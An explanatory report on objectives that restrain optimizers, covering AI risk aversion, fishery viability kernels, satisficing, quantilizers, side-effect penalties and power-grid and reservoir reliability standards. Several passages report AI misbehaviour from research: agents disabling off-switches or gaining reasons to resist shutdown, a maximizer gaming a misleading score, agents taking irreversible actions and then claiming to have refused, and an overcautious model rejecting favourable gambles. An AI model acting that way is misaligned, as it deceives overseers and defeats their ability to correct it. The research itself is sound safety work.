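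The coefficient would also be far too high for a farm. With a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, an agent would prefer a certain $70 to a 50% chance of a $100,000 crop. The proposal therefore limits the caution to the AI's own resources. Owners could still have the AI take whatever risks they want with their money by designing its payments accordingly, as hedge funds do with traders who are cautious about their own savings. Such an AI might plant all 100 hectares with A if the owner wanted the highest mean. Conversely, an AI that maximizes the CVaR of the harvest might take large risks to gain money or computing power for itself.

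Training can produce some of this caution, but not yet reliably. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. With the best methods, its rate of choosing the safe, cooperative option rose from 2% to around 70%. They conclude that this isn't consistent enough for a failsafe.

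Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they always had it in their instructions. The description limits the caution to the AI's own resources and tells the AI to follow a user's preferences about the user's money. On the two Gemma models, the caution carried over strongly to computing time and more weakly to a user's money. The caution wasn't meant to affect decisions about a user's money, so the weaker effect there is better but still unwanted. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious in one test, where it rejected all the gambles in a set even though its target utility function slightly favored them.

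In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, critics doubted that caution learned in training would last in an AI with seriously wrong goals. They also suggested that a cautious AI might refuse every deal and wait until it was almost certain to win. Thornley's side replied that risk aversion is meant as a backup to good goals, and that developers could get valuable work and evidence from such an AI before it became that powerful. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that small payments wouldn't restrain an AI that was nearly sure of success.

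Dhoot and colleagues also found that, as a side effect, character training strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards over larger later ones. They measured this with written questions, so it may not affect how the models act. If it did, a model managing a farm would be more likely to wear out the soil after this training.

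## Which objectives limit how hard a system pushes?

Even conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives no extra weight to a hazard that the model leaves out. Other objectives rely less on probability estimates and restrict what a system may do to raise its score, for example by protecting a resource stock, stopping at a target or penalizing irreversible changes.

### A floor under the stock

The most direct way to protect soil, water or fish is a constraint:

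maximize the harvest, subject to stock ≥ floor in every period

If the floor is high enough, any policy that obeys it is safe in Barfuss and colleagues' sense, whether or not it is optimal. But a stock can be above its floor and already certain to fall below it. Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory addresses this with the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within every limit forever. From any state outside the kernel, the system will eventually break a limit, whatever the manager does.

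If the numbers for the fishery in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* are multiplied by a hundred, a full stock is 1,000 tonnes and a stock of S tonnes grows by 0.4 × S × (1 − S ÷ 1,000) tonnes a year. Growth peaks at 100 tonnes a year when the stock is 500. Suppose the floor is 200 tonnes and a town needs at least 84 tonnes of fish a year. At a stock of 300 tonnes, growth is 84. Below 300 it is less, so the town's catch shrinks the stock, which lowers growth again. A stock that starts at 250 tonnes falls below the floor in the fifth year. The kernel therefore starts at 300 tonnes, which is 100 tonnes above the floor.

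| Fish needed each year | Lowest safe stock if the growth rate is 0.4 | Lowest safe stock if it is 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 t | 200 t | 211 t |
| 64 t | 200 t | 309 t |
| 84 t | 300 t | none |
| 100 t | 500 t | none |

*Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*, by Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp, gives a simple test for whether a fishery can maintain both a stock floor and a minimum harvest. It can do so from every stock above the floor only if growth at the floor covers the harvest. Here, that growth covers a harvest of up to 64 tonnes. If the town needs more, someone will have to choose between keeping the stock above the floor and taking the minimum harvest when the stock gets low.

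The last column of the table is relevant to the common objection that nobody knows exactly where the thresholds are. If the growth rate is really 0.3, no stock is large enough to supply 84 tonnes a year indefinitely. But a town that needs only 50 tonnes is safe with almost the same stock as it would need at the higher growth rate. A modest demand leaves room for error about the biology that a demand close to the maximum does not. If the higher growth rate is correct, however, taking only 50 tonnes gives up half of what the fishery could supply.

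*Viable harvest of monotone bioeconomic models* (De Lara, Gajardo and Ramírez, 2009) estimates viability kernels for models of the Chilean sea bass and alfonsino fisheries, and *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) does the same for hake and anchovy off Peru. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) applies the idea to a lake and the farms around it. From some starting points, even the most severe controls can't preserve both the clear water and the farmers' livelihoods. A kernel is only as reliable as the model behind it, so an AI system that uses one needs an estimate of how far the kernel's boundary would move if the model were wrong.

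### Operating at the edge

An optimizer goes right up to the limit, as it does with a chance constraint. If the fishery holds 700 tonnes and the town needs 84 a year, a system that maximizes this year's catch within the kernel takes 484 tonnes and leaves exactly 300. After that it can catch only 84 tonnes a year, although a stock of 500 would supply 100.

The stock also has no margin. One year with growth 10% below normal leaves about 292 tonnes, which is outside the kernel. If the town keeps taking 84 tonnes a year, the stock falls below the floor sixteen years later. Cutting the catch by about 10 tonnes in the following year would repair the damage, but after ten more years of full catches, the cut would have to be 46 tonnes.

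People also push resources toward their limits. In Eisenack and colleagues' model, scientists recommend a total catch and fishing firms bargain over it. If the scientists recommend a catch exactly equal to the stock's natural growth, the firms negotiate a higher one whenever the recommendation restricts them. The stock then declines, even if the scientists' estimate is perfect.

One remedy is to reward an agent for keeping its distance. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, trained agents to maximize

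reward + α × entropy

where entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. If n actions are safe, a safe agent's entropy can't exceed ln(n), which is 1.39 for four actions and 0 for one. States near a limit have fewer safe actions, so the agent scores better by staying away from them. In a grid world with a cliff, raising α moved the agent's path farther from the edge and also made it longer. The trained agents stayed safe when random errors disturbed their actions more than they had in training. This is a test of faulty execution, and it doesn't show how an agent would cope with a wrong growth rate.

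Builders of language-model agents can also state limits in words. In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models list possible safety constraints before acting and then search for actions within them. The method cut the growth in toxicity by 39% when GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, and it cut the rate of harmful side effects by about 15% on a second benchmark. These partial reductions are useful, but a farm that must never pump an aquifer below a certain level needs software that blocks the pump regardless of the model's output.

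### Two goods that can't replace each other

Floors protect the things someone thought to measure and set a minimum for. Concave aggregation is a gentler method that gives each good its own diminishing returns in the score.

Suppose a farm divides 100 units of water between a crop and a wetland, and each unit is worth 3 points to the crop and 1 to the wetland. If the objective is the sum, 3c + w, where c and w are the units each receives, every unit moved to the crop gains 2 points, so the wetland gets nothing. If the objective is a sum of square roots, √(3c) + √w, the best division is 75 units for the crop and 25 for the wetland. This scores 20, compared with 17.3 when the crop gets everything. When the wetland has no water, giving it one unit raises its part of the score by 1 and lowers the crop's part by less than 0.09.

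The square root prevents complete neglect but doesn't guarantee the wetland enough water. The wetland's share falls to 9 units if water is worth ten times as much to the crop, and to 1 unit if it is worth a hundred times as much. If the wetland dies with less than 20 units, the objective needs a term such as log(w − 20), which falls toward minus infinity as the wetland's share, w, approaches 20. *AETDICE* (2026) tested a term of this kind on a simulated walking robot. The robot collapsed when it optimized only a measure of efficiency that combined forward movement with energy use. Adding log(safety score − threshold), with the threshold set at 80% of the highest achievable safety score, kept it upright.

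The result also depends on where the builder applies the curve. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a widely used approach that applies it to the average return on each goal. Suppose the crop and the wetland now count equally, and a plan gives all the water to the crop one year and all of it to the wetland the next. Each gets 50 units on average, so the plan scores √50 + √50 = 14.1, the same as an even split every year. But a wetland that is dry every second year may not survive. If the farm scores each year separately and then averages the scores, the alternating plan scores only 10.

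A related experiment with a language model gives some support to training on objectives with diminishing returns, the remedy Pihlakas and Kuriakose proposed in *BioBlue*. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two scores are simply added, a response that scores 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness ties with one that scores 1 for each. The researchers left the helpfulness score unchanged, doubled any negative harmlessness score and replaced a positive harmlessness score r with log(1 + r). The second response then scores higher, with a total of about 1.7 against −1.

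A larger model judged the results and, excluding ties, preferred the new model's responses in 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. The penalty is still finite, so a response with scores of 9 and −3 would total 3 and beat both. A farm objective built this way would likewise let a large enough harvest outweigh ruined soil.

### Stopping at a target

A system can also stop improving a result once it is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding an acceptable one.

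*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) represents Simon's idea of satisficing with a utility of 1 for outcomes above the target and 0 for the rest. An agent that maximizes the average of this utility maximizes its chance of reaching the target, which is Roy's safety-first rule. It would still use any amount of resources to raise that chance from 99.0% to 99.1%.

A true satisficer accepts any plan that meets its target. If the manager with 100 hectares asks for a mean harvest of at least 800 tonnes, any plan with at least a third of the land in crop A is acceptable, including one that plants only crop A. Satisficing doesn't favor that extreme plan, but it doesn't rule it out. The target can also be too high for any plan to meet, as a mean of 950 tonnes would be here. The learning rule in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* never stops exploring if its target can't be met.

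An upper limit helps. A target of 800 to 830 tonnes leaves only the plans with 34 to 53 hectares of A, each of which has a 1% chance of a shortfall. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, developed a planner for such targets, which they call aspirations, that can handle several measures at once. The user specifies a set of acceptable averages, for instance for yield and water use, and the planner works as follows:

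1. It calculates which averages are still achievable from each state. For one measure this is a range. For d measures it is a shape with d + 1 corners, each set by one reference policy, so yield and water need three.
2. It picks a candidate action by any criterion the builder likes.
3. If that action would miss the target, the planner mixes it at random with actions that miss in other directions, so that the average comes out right.
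4. After seeing what happens, it sets a new target for the remaining steps and repeats the process.

If the target is achievable and the model is correct, the expected totals will fall within the acceptable set. Because many policies meet the target, the builder can choose among them cautiously, for example by preferring actions with low variance or actions close to a default policy. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing even these safety criteria. They suggest using them as weights in a random choice, because a randomly chosen adequate action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

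The guarantee is weak because it covers only averages. Suppose the manager's target is exactly 825 tonnes, the mean of the even split. The planner could toss a coin each year to decide whether to plant only A or only B. This meets the target but makes a shortfall ten times as likely as under the even split. The manager can rule out the coin toss by adding the probability of a harvest below 350 tonnes as a second measure, but this is a chance constraint and depends on knowing the odds.

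The planner also needs a complete, finite model in which no state recurs. A model of a growing season can meet the requirement that no state recurs if each state includes the day. Dima and colleagues report only preliminary results, with a single measure, for learning without a known model.

### Choosing among ordinary plans

Quantilizers are designed to guard against harms that nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the plans that farmers ordinarily choose. It ranks those plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

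No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

expected harm = Σ P(a) × harm(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × harm(a)

where P(a) is the chance that the quantilizer picks plan a. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 ruins the farm for some unforeseen reason, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of picking such a plan. A maximizer might pick one every time. The bound holds without anyone knowing what the harm is, which no version of CVaR can offer.

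*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilizing has the best available guarantee when plans can be far worse than their scores suggest but not far better. If hidden losses are limited, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or copying people. If neither hidden losses nor hidden gains are limited, only copying has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that quantilizing is worth the risk only if some fairly common plans do much better than the average plan.

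Carey also compared the methods on three simple games with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, so the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. Quantilizers outperformed the maximizer in all three games, but they clearly outperformed imitation in only one and were somewhat worse in the other two. So the evidence that quantilizers are safer than maximizers is stronger than the evidence that they improve on ordinary practice.

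If ordinary practice is monoculture, a quantilizer inherits it. In 1970, at least 85% of US corn carried Texas cytoplasm. With q = 0.1, the bound on the chance of picking such corn is 0.85 ÷ 0.1, or 850%, so it provides no protection. The same is true of any weakness that more than a fraction q of ordinary plans share. Randomness does help when many farms share an adviser, because a hundred farms that sample separately won't all get the same plan.

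Quantilizers also give weaker protection when decisions are repeated. Suppose ordinary farmers overwork a field in one year out of ten, independently of earlier years, and these are the years with the highest yields. The chance that they overwork it ten years in a row is one in ten billion. But a quantilizer that picks from the best tenth of plans every year could overwork the field every time. If it instead picks one ten-year plan from the best tenth of ordinary ten-year plans, the chance of such a run is at most one in a billion. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it assumes that harms are independent, which probably isn't true of soil damage that builds up.

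Related methods penalize an agent for departing from a reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the situations the agent and the reference policy get into, as well as their actions. This improved performance on the true objective in every environment tested. However, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) warns that staying close to a poor reference policy limits how well the agent can do, while loosening the penalty lets it exploit errors in the proxy.

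*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) proves that randomness alone can limit the optimizer's curse. If the scoring errors are normally distributed, adding noise to the selection makes the average overestimate level off as the number of options rises. The limit is the variance of the errors divided by the noise level, so it is 0.5 when the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise level is 2.

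### Keeping options open

A further group of methods penalizes changes that are hard to undo. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, gave an agent a set of side goals and subtracted from its reward

λ × Σ |value after acting − value after doing nothing| ÷ Σ value after doing nothing

where each value is how well the agent could still pursue one of the side goals. For example, suppose the side goals for a piece of land are vegetables, cattle and forest, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Draining the wetland would change these values to 12, 9 and 0. The changes add up to 13, and 13 ÷ 30 is 0.43. With λ at 0.67, the agent drains the wetland only if doing so raises its main reward by more than 0.29. The gain for vegetables counts against the agent too, because an agent that could increase its own abilities for free would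 have a reason to resist being switched off.

Turner and colleagues generated the side goals at random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in one of their small grid worlds. A few random goals can be enough because many goals depend on the same things, such as intact equipment or healthy land. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) later showed that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in much larger simulated worlds.

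The penalty can restrict an agent too much or too little. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task in the grid worlds, because finishing ended the episode and any chance of reaching the side goals. The simplest version also failed to stop the agent from disabling its off-switch, because it compared only the next step and the effect came later. The effects of erosion are also delayed, so a farm system would have to compare simulated decades. Once a stock is certain to collapse, doing nothing leads to the same result as overharvesting, so the penalty no longer discourages overharvesting.

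How an objective measures lost options also affects how hard a system pushes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that simply testing whether the agent can return to an earlier state ignores the size of the damage. Once a farmer plows the first of 100 hectares of ancient grassland, the original state is out of reach, so plowing the other 99 adds no penalty. Relative reachability instead measures how many states the agent has made harder to reach.

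Language-model agents don't yet reliably recognize when they shouldn't act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests them on pairs of similar tasks, one in which the agent should act and one in which it shouldn't. Some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

Ecologists keep options open through adaptive management, which Holling and others developed in the 1970s. Managers treat each policy as an experiment, monitor the results and adjust. This handles unknown thresholds better than a fixed penalty on change, because an agent that avoids disturbing anything learns little about how the system responds. But it works only for changes that managers can reverse, so it makes sense to try a new crop rotation on one field before using it everywhere.

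Eisenack and colleagues describe a rule of this kind that needs no estimate of the number of fish. For a fishery with a long history:

- If the stock is growing, raise the recommended catch.
- If it is shrinking and the catch is above the required minimum, lower the recommendation.
- If it is shrinking and the catch is already below the minimum, stop fishing until it recovers.

In the model, this rule keeps a healthy fishery within its limits and usually restores a damaged one. The model leaves out the cost of changing quotas often, and it assumes that managers can tell whether the stock is growing. In the 300-tonne example, the stock loses less than 2 tonnes in the first year after the bad season, a loss too small for any survey to detect.

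### Losing to less cautious competitors

Cautious systems can look worse than reckless ones for a long time. The manager who limits the chance of a shortfall to 1% harvests about 912 tonnes in a good year, compared with 1,000 for a neighbor who plants only A. Out of a hundred such neighbors, about 35 would have no failure in ten years, and they would top any ranking of farms by results. A landowner who chose an AI system from that ranking would probably pick a reckless one. If one failed harvest closes a farm, the other 65 would be missing from the ranking.

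The problem is worse with a shared stock, because someone else may take the fish or water that a cautious user leaves behind. *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2025) offers a reason for hope, because rational competitors have their own reasons to stay inside the viable region if leaving it permanently destroys everyone's future income. But they have to know where the boundary is and, like the selfish optimizers that shared the energy reserve, they will stay inside it only if they care enough about later years.

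A limit that binds every user removes most of the disadvantage of being cautious, because rivals can't take what a cautious user leaves. The limit has to be costly to break. In the fishery model of Eisenack and colleagues, the actual catch comes closer to the scientists' recommendation as the cost to firms of exceeding it rises.

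## How do power grids and reservoirs build reliability into their objectives?

For decades, operators of power grids and water systems have looked for the cheapest plan that passes a reliability test. Grid operators use two main tests. They apply one every few minutes to the plants already running, and use the other years ahead to work out how many plants will be needed.

### The cheapest dispatch that survives a failure

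A grid operator's software repeatedly decides how much each power plant should produce. In its simplest form, it solves

minimize Σ cost × output, subject to total output = demand and every line within its limit

The N−1 rule also requires the grid to stay within its limits after the sudden loss of any one of its N components, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant.

Suppose a city needs 500 megawatts (MW) of power. Distant plants can supply it for $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) over two identical lines that can each carry 300 MW. A gas plant in the city can supply it for $60 per MWh.

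| Dispatch | Distant plants | City gas plant | Cost per hour | If one line fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest | 500 MW | 0 MW | $10,000 | The other line must carry 500 MW |
| N−1 | 300 MW | 200 MW | $18,000 | The other line carries 300 MW |
| N−1, if a line can carry 400 MW for 15 minutes | 400 MW | 100 MW | $14,000 | The gas plant adds 100 MW within 15 minutes |

The cheapest dispatch puts 250 MW on each line, which causes no problem until one fails. The other line then overloads and disconnects, and the city loses power. The third dispatch halves the cost of the N−1 rule, but it depends on the gas plant responding in time.

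Planners price a blackout using the value of lost load, which is the cost to customers of each MWh they need but don't get. At $35,000 per MWh, a four-hour blackout of the whole city costs $70 million. The extra $8,000 an hour then pays for itself on average only if a line fails about once a year or more. The N−1 rule requires the spending even if a line fails once in fifty years. Under this rule, planners prepare for the worst case on a list of single failures, so they don't have to estimate how likely each one is.

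The rule works well when failures are independent. If a grid has 1,000 components that each fail about once every 10,000 hours, exactly one fails in about 9% of hours and two or more fail in only 0.5%. After a failure, operators also rearrange generation so that the grid can survive the next one. But the rule doesn't cover a storm that disables ten plants at once.

### One day in ten years

For long-range planning, US utilities have commonly aimed for a shortage of power on no more than one day in ten years. The measure is the loss-of-load expectation,

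LOLE = Σ P(available capacity < demand)

summed over the days of the year, and the standard requires it to be at most 0.1. Brattle's *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning* (2021) describes this as the main and often the only basis on which the industry has decided how much spare capacity to hold.

The standard has a weak foundation. The industry had widely recognized it by 1960 and justified it mainly on numerical grounds, probably because computers were so limited, according to *Reliability Metrics*, Rocha Garrido's 2022 presentation for the eastern US grid operator PJM. Planners also disagree about what the standard means. In a report for the federal energy regulator, Brattle found that differences in definitions and accounting change the required reserves by more than five percentage points.

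An economic standard would add capacity until one more megawatt costs as much as the shortages it prevents:

yearly cost of 1 MW = value of lost load × expected hours of shortage per year

If a megawatt of capacity costs $100,000 a year and lost load is worth $35,000 per MWh, the best plan accepts about 2.9 hours of shortage a year. By this reckoning, the traditional standard of one shortage every ten years is very cautious. If each shortage lasts three hours, the standard allows an average of only 0.3 hours a year, which is the best choice only if lost load is worth about $333,000 per MWh.

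But a single price can't represent the harm of every shortage. Four days without power in freezing weather can kill people, while an hour without it on a mild evening is a nuisance. LOLE has a similar weakness because it counts shortages but doesn't measure their size. A one-hour cut of 1,000 MW and a 70-hour cut of 10,000 MW can each count as one event, although the second leaves 700 times as much demand unmet. ESIG's *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (2024), by a group of power-system engineers, therefore considers other measures, including conditional value at risk.

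Texas adopted a broader standard in August 2024. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that the state's grid operator also proposed limits on the size and duration of shortages because their average frequency misses extreme events. Under the Texas Administrative Code, simulated shortages must average no more than one in ten years. They must also last less than 12 hours, with a 1% tolerance for exceeding that limit, which makes the duration rule a chance constraint. The size of a shortage must stay within what the operator can safely rotate among customers, so that nobody is without power for long.

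### Texas, February 2021

The state had learned the need for those limits from a disaster. Before the winter of 2020–2021, ERCOT expected to have 49.8% more capacity than it needed at the winter peak. Its most extreme planning case combined very high demand with plant outages at the 95th percentile, and still left a little to spare. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the federal energy regulator and the body that writes North American grid standards, compares these plans with what happened:

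| | Extreme planning case | February 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak demand | 67,208 MW | 76,819 MW (estimate without power cuts) |
| Plant outages | 13,953 MW | 34,000 MW (average over two days) |

A 95th percentile doesn't show how bad the remaining 5% of cases can be. ERCOT also examined low wind separately from its most extreme case. If planners had combined low wind with extreme demand and extreme outages, they would have found a deficit of 3,927 MW.

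Outages on this scale would be practically impossible if plants failed independently. With 340 independent plants of 250 MW, each out of service 10% of the time, an average of 8,500 MW would be unavailable, with a standard deviation of about 1,400 MW. Losing 34,000 MW would be 18 standard deviations above the mean. Murphy, Sowell and Apt note in *A Model of Correlated Generator Failures and Recoveries* that most planning models assumed independence even though researchers had already shown the assumption to be wrong. *Resource Adequacy Risks to the Bulk Power System* lists weather, interrupted fuel supplies and parts with a common defect as reasons plants fail together.

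During the February 2021 freeze in Texas and neighboring states, freezing equipment caused 44% of the power plant failures and fuel problems caused 31%, mostly because gas supplies had collapsed. The gas and power systems also disrupted each other. Gas wells and processing plants need electricity, and power cuts caused about a fifth of the fall in gas production, according to FERC and NERC. Most of the gas facilities that investigators surveyed were not protected from the power cuts that grid operators ordered to keep the grid from collapsing.

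Early on February 15, operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 MW of plants from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They succeeded by cutting off power to customers. The cuts later peaked at 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died, most of them because of the outages.

Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic loss at $80 to $130 billion. If ERCOT had cut the full 20,000 MW for three days, the loss would come to about $56,000 to $90,000 per MWh. The actual cuts were smaller, which makes the cost per MWh higher, though some of the damage came from power lines the storm brought down.

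Geographic diversity helped the neighboring grids. The operator MISO imported nearly 13,000 MW from farther east, where the weather was milder, while ERCOT's links to other grids could bring in little more than 1,000 MW. The cold was also foreseeable. Dallas and Houston had been colder on several days in 1983, and regulators had recommended better winter protection after a similar event in 2011. Plant owners' stated design limits were unreliable too, since 81% of the freezing failures occurred at temperatures above those limits.

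Shared failures can also start with customers. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) identified four groups of very large electricity users that might disconnect together when the voltage dips. Each group could remove more demand at once than the 3,200 MW that ERCOT thinks the grid can safely lose.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, a mild, sunny day with plenty of generation, because the voltage rose too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth through a grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. If a plant that is absorbing it disconnects, the voltage rises, which can make other plants disconnect to protect themselves.

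The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, gives the sequence of the blackout. At 12:32:57, a transformer at a plant near Granada tripped, and 355 MW of generation was lost. Nineteen seconds later, another 727 MW was lost near Badajoz, followed within about two seconds by 928 MW across several provinces. By 12:33:21, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The last link, a direct-current line to France, failed three seconds later, leaving mainland Spain and Portugal without power.

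The panel found no single cause. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants didn't meet their voltage-control requirements and faced no financial penalty for it. Operators had to manually connect reactors, which are devices that absorb reactive power. Only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

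Spain's voltage rules also left very little margin. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the highest permitted voltage was at most 5 kV below the level at which they could disconnect en masse.

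Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion." That is true of the whole sequence, but the first of the three large losses began with one transformer, and each loss helped to cause the next. An N−1 check is only as accurate as its model of how the rest of the grid will respond, and Red Eléctrica had assumed in its calculations that every plant would meet its obligations. The research institute EPRI adds that fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025, after one became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it.

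Emergency systems worked as designed but still failed because they were built mainly to handle a shortage of generation. They cut off customers when the grid's frequency falls, which doesn't stop a rise in voltage. The measures operators had used to damp two earlier oscillations also raised the voltage as a side effect. The panel recommends automatic reactors, plants that respond directly to voltage, and defense plans that cover fast voltage changes. It didn't assign legal responsibility.

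### Firm yield and the worst drought on record

Reservoir managers face slower failures. Their traditional measure is firm yield, the largest constant amount of water that a reservoir could have supplied every year through the worst drought on record. Ignoring evaporation, and assuming that the reservoir starts full, it is

firm yield = the lowest value, over every run of n years, of (storage + inflow in those years) ÷ n

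Suppose a reservoir holds 100 million cubic meters, and the three worst years on record brought 30, 40 and 50 million. The firm yield is (100 + 30 + 40 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 73 million a year. Customers could draw that much through a repeat of the worst drought, but not through a slightly longer one. A fourth year with an inflow of 40 million would reduce the safe supply to 65 million a year.

When supply runs short, the manager can choose between rare large cuts and frequent small ones. For example, the same drought might leave customers short by 30 million units in a single year, or by 10 million units in each of three years if restrictions start early. If harm grows with the square of the shortage, early restrictions reduce total harm by two thirds (from 900 to 300), though they triple the number of years with a shortage. A measure of reliability that only counts years with a shortage would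 favor waiting. Engineers therefore also measure how severe shortages are and how quickly supply recovers.

Reed and Herman (2016), in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change*, ask what risk of failure should trigger restrictions on demand. A trigger like this can respond to both storage and forecasts, whereas firm yield fixes the supply in advance.

### Which plan is robust?

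Historical records are a poor guide to the future if the climate and population are changing. Robust decision making starts from the plans instead of a forecast. Analysts simulate each plan in many possible futures, without first deciding how likely each future is, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the plans to remove the worst weaknesses, and decision-makers judge whether the conditions that still cause failure are plausible enough to matter.

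They still need a way to compare plans that fail in different futures. Suppose a town needs 80 million cubic meters of water a year and has three plans:

| Plan | Wet future | Average future | Dry future | Very dry future |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take more from the river | 120 | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Enlarge the reservoir | 95 | 90 | 82 | 50 |
| Rely on desalination | 75 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

The river plan has the highest mean if the four futures are equally likely. Desalination has the best worst case, although it never supplies the 80 million the town needs. The reservoir plan meets the need in three of the four futures, more than either other plan. It also has the smallest maximum regret, at 25 million, compared with 30 million for the river and 45 million for desalination. A plan's maximum regret is the largest gap between its result and the best result any plan achieves in the same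 future.

The rankings differ because the measures differ in which futures they count, whether they compare results with a target or with other plans, and how they combine those results. In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015) compared ways of generating plans, sampling futures, measuring robustness and identifying the most important uncertainties for the water supply shared by several cities in North Carolina. Different choices led to substantially different plans.

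Herman and colleagues recommend searching for new plans instead of comparing a fixed list, and testing which uncertainties matter instead of assuming they are known. To compare the final plans, they favor measuring the share of futures in which each plan meets several requirements chosen by the people affected. This makes the targets explicit, but like a chance constraint, it counts a narrow miss the same as a disastrous one. If an AI system were told only to find a "robust" plan, whoever wrote its code would make all of these choices.

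### What AI does on the grid

In the documents that grid organizations published in 2025, AI mostly forecasts and advises. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that improves forecasts and gives operators recommendations in real time, so that they can make faster decisions. Other software and people then act on that information:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
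| --- | --- |
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Increasingly, machine learning |
| Setting each plant's output | A numerical optimizer with fixed limits |
| Disconnecting equipment that exceeds its limits | Automatic relays with fixed settings |
| Ordering emergency power cuts | Human operators, with automatic cuts if frequency falls too far |
| Choosing the reliability standard | Regulators, utilities and grid operators |

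A bad forecast can cause harm even if AI never controls a switch. If a forecasting model underestimates demand by 3,000 MW, the optimizer will schedule too little generation, and operators will have to use reserves meant for plant failures. The fixed limits prevent a dispatch that would overload a line in the optimizer's model of the grid, but they can't correct errors in its inputs.

Organizations are also preparing for generative AI. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a slide deck from a US national laboratory, lists reluctance to oversimplify and deference to expertise among its principles for operating a grid. The International Society of Automation (2025) distinguishes generative AI from older machine learning and proposes "bright-line criteria" for regulators of critical infrastructure.

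Keeping a person in charge isn't always safer, because there may be too little time to act. Operators in Texas had minutes and used them well, but the people who had to connect reactors in Spain had only seconds. For Spain, the panel proposes simple automatic control, which engineers can test against known voltages and which doesn't require a learning system.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical infrastructure, including the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight, and ensure suitable accuracy and robustness. Organizations that use them must monitor their performance and assign competent people to oversee them.

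These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period for systems that reach the market before the duties begin. The Act will generally apply to those systems only if their design later changes significantly.

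Not every AI system in these sectors is high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out. A program that prevents a dangerous overload is much more clearly high-risk than one that forecasts next week's demand, even though a poor forecast can also contribute to a shortage. The Act also doesn't specify an acceptable number of blackouts, so an AI system could meet all the Act's requirements while optimizing for a reliability standard that is too lax.

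### Who accepts the risk and who bears it?

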